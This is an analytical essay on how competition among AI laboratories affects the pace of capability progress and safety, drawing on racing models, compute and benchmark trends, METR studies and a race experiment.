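- The contest. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a laboratory's odds without deciding the matter. A laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of 33. For each laboratory this makes a month of delay 2.5 percent more costly, or 2.75 percent in all.
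- The hazard externality. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger, and its rivals get the benefit for nothing. It accepts a month's delay only if the value of a month, counted for the whole industry, is three times its own cost.

Multiplying 2.75 by three gives about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The table shows the results, with the 37 months calculated from the formula above.

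| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest alone eliminates 91 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. It is only 39 percent if the hazard externality is removed first, and the average over the two orders is about 65 percent.

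### What went into the 18 and the 69 months

Gan's figure of 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as are the number of companies and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe. He also assumed that racing laboratories use 50 percent of their compute for research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the three laboratories in his model chose that share. The size of the prize, the growth of compute and the discount rate are further assumptions. Only the 69-month figure is a result of the calculation, and it depends on all of these assumptions.

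The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for sensible laboratories to rush through a period they believed to be that dangerous. It does not measure how much competition speeds up AI. The common rule is also extreme, because 0.06 percent of compute is close to a halt. It maximizes only the laboratories' expected profits, leaving out customers, who might want better models sooner, and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

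The AI Futures Project's 75 percent is the assumption most open to dispute, and Gan repeated the exercise with 25 percent:

| Probability of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
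| Contest's share of the difference, average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

The 48 months again come from the formula. Racing is still much faster than the common rule, but by a smaller margin. On average, the hazard externality now accounts for more of the difference in risk than the contest does.

If the danger is below about 12 percent, the exercise no longer works, because the laboratories would use more than half their compute for research even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which is below that level. Gan argues that the probability for a rapid takeoff should be higher than these estimates, since they also cover slower and safer futures. That is reasonable, but many researchers would think even his cautious lower case of 25 percent is high.

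The length of the takeoff matters too. If it took racing laboratories 36 months instead of 18, it would take 84 months under a common rule. Takeoff would then be 2.3 times as fast under racing as under the common rule, compared with 3.8 times in the main case. If the racing period were shorter than about 13 months, the laboratories would not choose a 50 percent share, however strong the contest.

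### More laboratories

Gan's takeoff period lasts 28 months with two laboratories, 18 with three, and just under 15 with four or five, which put all the compute they can into research. Competition speeds up research here because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from and a smaller share of the danger. Loury's explanation, that each additional laboratory adds another chance of a lucky discovery, does not apply because discovery in Gan's model does not depend on luck.

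This result depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given research share, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many laboratories it has. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, the laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case he tried, up to five laboratories.

He also gave every new laboratory its own full supply of compute, so more laboratories meant more resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. Three laboratories that share one laboratory's resources are now faster than the original, unlike in the earlier example, because each puts a larger share into speed. As an invented example, suppose one laboratory uses 60 percent of its resources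 for speed and has a 10 percent annual hazard of discovery. If three smaller ones use 80 percent, their combined hazard is 13.3 percent, and the expected wait falls from 10 years to 7.5. The extra resources for speed are taken from safety, so the result is also more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had made a related argument about cutting safety to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can make AGI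 safer, because a firm can then work both quickly and carefully.

### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would share a single frontier. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because any laboratory's research would move everyone forward and endanger everyone equally. The laboratories would then slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to.

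This seems to contradict what happened after GPT-3, when OpenAI's papers helped others catch up. One difference is that OpenAI published some of its methods months later and did not release the model, so it still had a lead to defend. Gan lists delays, private research and foreign competitors as reasons why openness in practice falls short of the ideal.

A less obvious difference is that Gan's shared frontier advances with the average of the laboratories' research efforts, not their sum. Three laboratories that pool their findings therefore progress no faster than one of them would alone. In the example with the 12 approaches, sharing results saved three months. Gan's assumption rules out such savings, so his result shows that openness can weaken the incentive to rush, but not that it would slow research overall.

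### One laboratory slows down

Unlike a common rule, a cautious laboratory can limit only its own research. When one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level the common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35. By the formula, they would finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

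Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful about what a single firm can do. In their model, if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory would keep without winning, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so the rivals do not react to a small cut.

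Using more compute for safety does not necessarily slow laboratories down either. In Gan's model, if all three laboratories must use 25 percent of their compute for safety instead of 5, they raise their research share from 50 percent to 75, the maximum possible, because rushing has become less dangerous. The takeoff period shrinks to about 16 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

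## How fast capabilities advanced after 2020 and what competition explains

The pace of AI progress between GPT-3 and late 2026 depends on the measure. The compute used for the largest models grew by a fairly steady factor each year, while test scores rose slowly at first and much faster from 2024. Rivalry among the laboratories grew over the same years, but so did revenue, chip production and the help AI developers got from AI, so it is hard to attribute the progress to any one of them.

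### Training compute and its cost

OpenAI used 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many after 5.1 years. That gives a yearly factor of

(5 × 10²⁶ / (3.14 × 10²³))^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.2

Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, and a competitor may have trained something larger without saying so. If the estimate is off by a factor of two in either direction, growth is still between 3.7 and 4.9 times a year. Epoch's own trend for frontier language models is growth of 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 4 to 6. That trend is probably higher because GPT-3 was unusually large for its date, so a calculation that starts there understates growth.

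Most of the growth came from spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed 5. Counted in doublings, spending accounts for nearly 80 percent of the growth:

ln 3.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.78

An Epoch analysis reproduced by Longterm Wiki found slower cost growth, 2.4 times a year, for 45 models from 2016 to 2024. Using that figure lowers the share to a little over half. With either figure, the decision to pay for larger runs mattered a great deal, and a rival can influence that decision.

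However, a model that uses less compute can be more capable. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, though Epoch's estimate of its compute, also speculative, is about an eighth of Grok 4's.

### Test scores

This score is on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch also used to measure China's lag. The index draws on more than 50 tests. It has no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

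| Released | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 162 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162 |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. The last row comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's trend line would have put the record at about 168 by mid-November, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 was roughly five months ahead of the trend. A single model can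 be an outlier, though, and 174 is near the upper edge of the range where Epoch expected nine out of ten new top scores to fall.

The index starts in 2023, so it doesn't cover the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. Epoch AI compared that improvement with the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains in both, but on different tests. A test that GPT-4 had nearly mastered could not measure how much better GPT-5 was, so it is unclear whether progress was faster before or after 2023.

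### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress in human working time. It gives people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve for the probability p that the model completes a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's first study, in March 2025, the horizon was about nine seconds for a version of GPT-3 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon therefore doubled 8.6 times in 57 months, or once every 6.6 months, close to the seven months METR calculated from all the models in its study, going back to 2019. Claude's horizon at 80 percent reliability was only about 15 minutes.

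Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a time horizon doubling time of four months, which fits only the models released since 2024. Epoch AI also finds that progress accelerated in 2024, by about 40 percent in METR's data and 90 percent on its own index.

These numbers have become harder to interpret as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore used a broader set of tasks for METR's November update. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others require judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on tasks that a computer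 can grade may be a poor guide to how well models do this kind of work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to find that the 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Data from real work is better for judging how useful AI is, but staff may give a better model vaguer and harder tasks, which would hide part of the improvement. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic.

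### What forecasters expected in 2020

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain and biological evolution as guides, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Her median was about 2050, and she gave transformative AI a probability of about 15 percent of arriving by 2036. Two years later she moved the median to 2040 and raised the probability for 2036 to 35 percent.

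Nobody can score those dates yet, but the assumptions behind them are easier to check:

| | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Compute needed for a given result | halves every 2 to 3 years | halved about every 8 months for language models |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $0.5 billion for Grok 4 |

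She underestimated progress in algorithms by a wide margin and in chips by a smaller one. But she expected a laboratory to spend more on one training run than anyone is known to have spent, and rivalry should affect that spending most directly. The algorithm estimate is the least certain of the three, with a range of about 5 to 14 months.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus also came to expect AGI sooner. A 2025 review by the careers organization 80,000 Hours found that their average forecast had dropped from 50 years away to five within four years. One Metaculus question, opened in 2020, asks when a single system will pass a simple Turing test, score 90 percent on a test of interpreting pronouns by common sense, beat three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics section and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. By 2023, GPT-4 had met one of these four conditions and nearly met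 another. It beat about 89 percent of students in SAT mathematics and scored 87.5 percent on a pronoun test of this kind.

Forecasts with a fixed date are a cleaner test of whether progress was faster than expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI model would reach by June 2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7 percent, but a Google model reached 50.3 percent.

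Forecasters mostly underestimated the pace, but not necessarily because they overlooked competition. Cotra's largest error was about how fast algorithms would improve, and Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting what a technique could do.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is probably the clearest example of a laboratory hurrying because of a rival's success. Three weeks after the release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had come back to review the company's plans, and that Google intended to show more than 20 new products that year. Google announced Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine the next day. "I want people to know that we made them dance," Microsoft's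 chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, referring to Google.

Competition from an outside rival then led Alphabet to merge Google Brain and DeepMind in April. The two laboratories, which had competed for the same chips, built Gemini together and released it in December.

Google took much longer to catch up in capability than to release a product. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 on Epoch's index. PaLM 2, Google's best model that May, scored 115, and the mid-sized version of Gemini, released that December, scored 117. Google did not have the top score until it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT. It had more reason to hurry during those months than before, and it moved people and chips accordingly. No one knows when Gemini would have been released without that pressure.

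GPT-4, the main advance of 2023, did not come from the race that followed ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, three months before that release.

Three years later, OpenAI was the one responding to Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025, and within two weeks the press reported that Altman had declared a "code red" of his own, telling staff to put off other projects and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained the lead. The company said it had been working on the model for months, which is plausible, since 23 days is too short to train and test a frontier model. Pressure from Google may have brought the release forward by days or weeks.

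### Seventeen changes of lead

GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took this faster turnover as a sign that competition had become much fiercer.

That reading has two problems. First, Epoch's September edition of the data, which also has 17 changes up to June 2026, shows only nine between companies. In the other eight, one OpenAI model overtook another. Counting only changes between companies raises the median time on top to about 11 weeks. Second, OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days (80 percent) from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5. The other leaders held the top spot briefly, for 16 days in one case.

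The other problem is that frequent releases make leads short even without competition. At 14 points a year, a single company would produce the same pattern if it released a model two points better every seven weeks.

Some of the margins are also tiny. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Epoch's July data but behind it in the September data. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

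The count shows that at least three companies could build models of nearly the same ability. Close rivals give a leader a reason to hurry, but competition may not be why the companies are so close. If all three buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, they will advance at a similar pace whether or not they are racing.

The year in which GPT-4 led is more suggestive of an effect from competition. OpenAI had no close public rival that year and released nothing clearly better than GPT-4. After Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, OpenAI released two improved models within 11 weeks. One would expect this of a company that slows down when it is ahead. But the two models together gained only about two points, and OpenAI must have started work on them before it lost the lead. Progress may also have been slow that year because the next generation of data centers took time to build.

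### Models released on the same day

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. Such coincidences look like companies trying to spoil each other's announcements, and some probably are. They are also less unlikely than they seem. In the first half of 2026, models in Epoch's table from Anthropic came out on six different days and models from OpenAI on five. All of those days were Tuesdays or Thursdays, of which there were 52. If both companies had picked their Tuesdays and Thursdays at random, the chance of at least one match would have been

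1 − (46 × 45 × 44 × 43 × 42) / (52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 47 percent

With half a dozen other companies releasing models too, some clusters are inevitable.

Press reports can also present a release as a response to a rival when the order of events doesn't support it. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* says OpenAI "answered" Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon by halving the price of a mid-tier model, but by the article's own dates, OpenAI's release came on 26 October and Google's on 28 October. OpenAI may have known that Google's release was coming.

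Even when a company releases a model in response to a competitor, the model may already have existed. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about three weeks after Google had taken the lead, but it had announced the model and its test results the previous December. Release dates are therefore weak evidence of how fast laboratories develop new abilities, though they are good evidence about marketing.

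### Growth that began before 2020

If competition after GPT-3 had greatly accelerated the field, compute should have grown faster after 2020 than before. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. That was much faster than any growth since. Later work with more models lowered the estimate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows compute growing 4.4 times a year since 2010, with most of the growth coming from higher spending.

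Suppose that 4.4 is what would have happened anyway and that competition caused the whole difference between that and the 5 of the years since 2020. After five years, compute would be higher by a factor of

(5 / 4.4)^5 ≈ 1.9

At a growth rate of 5 times a year, that is a head start of about five months. The calculation is crude because the two rates describe different sets of models, the earlier rate includes the years after 2020, and 4.4 is within Epoch's margin of error for the later rate.

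Competition can also have a growing effect while the growth rate stays constant. Multiplying a budget by 3.5 takes one manager's approval at $1 million but a board decision at $100 million, and without rivals, companies might have stopped long before reaching that level. Evidence from the late 2010s gives this some support. By OpenAI's estimate, training DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 2017, and GPT-3 used only about twice as many two and a half years later. Growth in the largest training runs had nearly stalled, and it picked up again once GPT-3 showed what a large language model could do.

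### Chips, algorithms and customers

Cheaper chips and better algorithms would have helped a laboratory without rivals just as much, although a rival may find the better algorithms first. Progress sped up most clearly in 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI already had several strong competitors when it introduced them, and the number of rivals did not jump comparably, so the simplest explanation for the speedup is the new technique. Competition may still have helped to spread it, since DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI's first.

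The effect of customer demand is harder to separate from the effect of competition. According to Epoch, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If a dollar buys 49 percent more performance each year, spending on these chips has grown by nearly 70 percent a year since 2024. ChatGPT surely caused much of the surge. But some companies bought chips to serve customers and others because they feared being left behind, and sales figures don't show how much each motive contributed.

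Most of the chips did not go to the race for AGI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. It attributes the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their revenue and funding. A monopolist would also have had revenue, perhaps more, since no competitor would have forced it to cut prices, but it would have had less need to spend the money on research.

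### AI that helps to build AI

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of the subject so far. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation lasted 11 weeks and covered models that Anthropic had not released. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

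Public models point the same way. The score of Anthropic's best public model on Epoch's index rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by roughly 25 a year from then until Fable 5.2. About three of the 27 points gained in the later period only closed the gap with OpenAI. The rest came largely from Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so the faster growth looks as much like a jump as a new trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models could be used to argue for a jump but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out.

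Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive. That can be compatible with a much smaller overall gain. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the total speedup is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. They were using much weaker models than today's, but people may still overestimate the speedup.

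This effect, whatever its size, came too late to explain most of the progress since 2020. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the amount of code each engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025. Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI, where contributors to its Codex software merged code that took very high effort on 2 percent of working days in mid-2025 and 8 percent a year later.

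Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said the material was commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Both reasons involve competitors, so in this case rivalry led a company to withhold knowledge that might have sped up the rest of the field.

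### What would count as a test

The best available comparison would use the laboratories' own plans. Before ChatGPT, Google must have had dates by which it expected to finish its next models. If the dates for language models moved forward after November 2022 while those for unrelated projects, such as weather prediction, did not, rivalry would be a likely cause. With A for the months of progress per year on language models and B for the same on other projects, the estimated effect is

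(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that helped both, such as better chips. But Google moved people from other work to chatbots, which would slow B down and make the effect of competition look too large. Google also learned from ChatGPT what customers wanted, so the estimate would include the effects of both learning and rivalry. An unexpected event that revealed a rival's strength but no new technique or market would separate these effects better, but such events are rare.

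Another way to test the effect of competition is to see whether leaders slow down when a rival suddenly weakens for reasons unrelated to their pace. The American chip controls of October 2022 weakened Chinese laboratories in this way. If fear of China had been driving American companies, they should have slowed a little. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, and its effect would have hidden any slowdown. The pauses at some laboratories in 2026 are a similarly flawed test, because the incidents that led to them also alarmed everyone else.

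Nobody appears to have published either comparison for frontier AI. Court cases have made public some of Google's and Microsoft's internal plans from those years, but only the parts relevant to the cases. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a laboratory will sometimes let outsiders see unreleased scores and interview its staff. The same access would let outsiders compare dated plans with what happened after each surprise from a rival.

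## When rivals cut safety and when they hold back

A laboratory that fears being overtaken can save time by doing less safety work. It can test a new model for two weeks instead of two months, or release it before anyone has explained an odd result. Outsiders rarely know what a laboratory skipped, and they can learn little about it from release dates and test scores. Most of the evidence on when competitors would cut safety and when they would slow down comes from game theory and one experiment.

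### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

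Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

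which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition:

s = Δ / e

If its lead is larger than e, it can afford total safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team would then get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting the leader and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back, so it has nothing to gain from undercutting. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team would get 0.4 by undercutting and only 0.3 by holding back, so the leader accepts the greater risk of disaster to keep the second team from undercutting it and winning.

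Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, which supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a laboratory with a healthy lead can be careful. Halving the enmity has the same effect, even if no one is far ahead. Armstrong and his coauthors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A promise to share the profits, as the Windfall Clause proposes, would also help.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

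Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. In one version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. The researchers thought this was close to the real situation, since laboratories know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build.

Capabilities in the model are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If nobody knows anything, all n teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also makes each of its victories riskier by ε, and it wins one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

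s = μ / (e × n)

again with a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

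In every row, safety is highest when teams don't know where they stand. They gain little on average from a small cut in safety, so they settle on a moderate or high level. Once teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that sees the second team close behind has to give up nearly all of its safety. Cases where the leader is very far ahead don't make up for this, because its safety can't rise above 1.

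In the last row, where enmity is lower, it is better for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. More teams usually mean more danger, but this effect can also reverse when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

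These results depend on each team making a single, final choice. A team that learns of a strong rival can't offer to slow down if the rival does too, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. The trade-off between safety and speed is also fixed, whereas a real laboratory may find that some safety work takes almost no time, or even improves its product.

### Why other industries do not race to the bottom

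Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributes this to regulators, courts and customers, who punish a company that sells a dangerous drug. The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI, thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily tell whether a complex model is safe, and even its developers may not know. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, which makes the threat of a lawsuit less of a deterrent.

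Askell and colleagues describe safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. The usual definition requires that cutting corners benefit a company whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues deliberately use a weaker definition, which requires only that it benefit a company given what that company expects the others to do. Under their definition, changing a company's expectations may be enough to change its behavior.

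An invented example shows the difference. The numbers are one company's payoffs, and its rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

or when p is above two-thirds. Two companies that trust each other will both be careful, and two that don't will both cut corners, although their interests are the same in either case. If the 3 were a 5, cutting corners would pay at any level of trust. Trust would then be useless by itself, and somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example with fines.

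Askell and her coauthors list five conditions that favor cooperation. One is high trust (p in the example), and the other four concern the payoffs: a large shared gain when everyone is careful (the 4), a small loss for a company that is careful alone (the 0), a small advantage from exploiting a careful rival (the 3), and a large shared loss when everyone cuts corners (the 2). The researchers suggest that companies should correct misconceptions about AI development, do safety research together, open more of their work to oversight and reward those that meet high standards.

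Companies can agree on a minimum of safety testing and still compete to build the better model. Antitrust law preserves some collective action problems, such as price wars, because customers benefit when companies fail to cooperate. But when companies compete by testing less, the public loses along with them.

The argument depends on a large advantage from being first, and Askell and her coauthors concede that there may not be one. A follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that the follower's advantage is often larger. Askell and her coauthors also note that a technology race may never end, in which case companies compete to stay ahead. Earlier theoretical work suggests that one company in such a race eventually gains a large lead and then has less reason to sacrifice safety. That has not happened in frontier AI so far. In late October 2026, Anthropic,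 OpenAI and Google were almost level on Epoch AI's index, and in Armstrong's model the leader is least safe when competitors are that close.

### When regulation helps and when it gets in the way

Regulation could solve the problem by penalizing companies that neglect safety, but it can also prevent worthwhile risks. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts tried to distinguish when it does each in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. A developer that ignores safety moves s times as fast but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

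If the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, what matters is the prize a developer can expect per unit of time. Two careful developers each get half a prize. Two careless ones each get half a prize s times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Being careful is better for both if

p > 1 − 1/s

If only one is careless, it wins the whole prize and the careful one gets nothing. Han and his coauthors assume that developers copy whichever behavior has done better. When half the field is careful, carelessness does better unless

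p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the chance of a setback is between them, developers cut corners even though they would all do better if nobody did, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, they are careful even without regulation. Below 33 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk, so a safety rule only slows useful work.

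In longer races, where ordinary income matters more than the prize, the researchers found cases in which developers were too careful and a policymaker should encourage risk. They recommended that policymakers, before writing the rules, find out how soon somebody could win. But the model counts only the developers' payoffs as welfare, so a government that also counted harm to the public would want to regulate at lower levels of risk.

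### An experiment with rival companies

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested how people behave in a similar race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, put them in pairs, and told each person that they were a company competing to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, after nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

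Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe in three of nine rounds, in a group with a maximum of 60 percent, faced a 20 percent risk.

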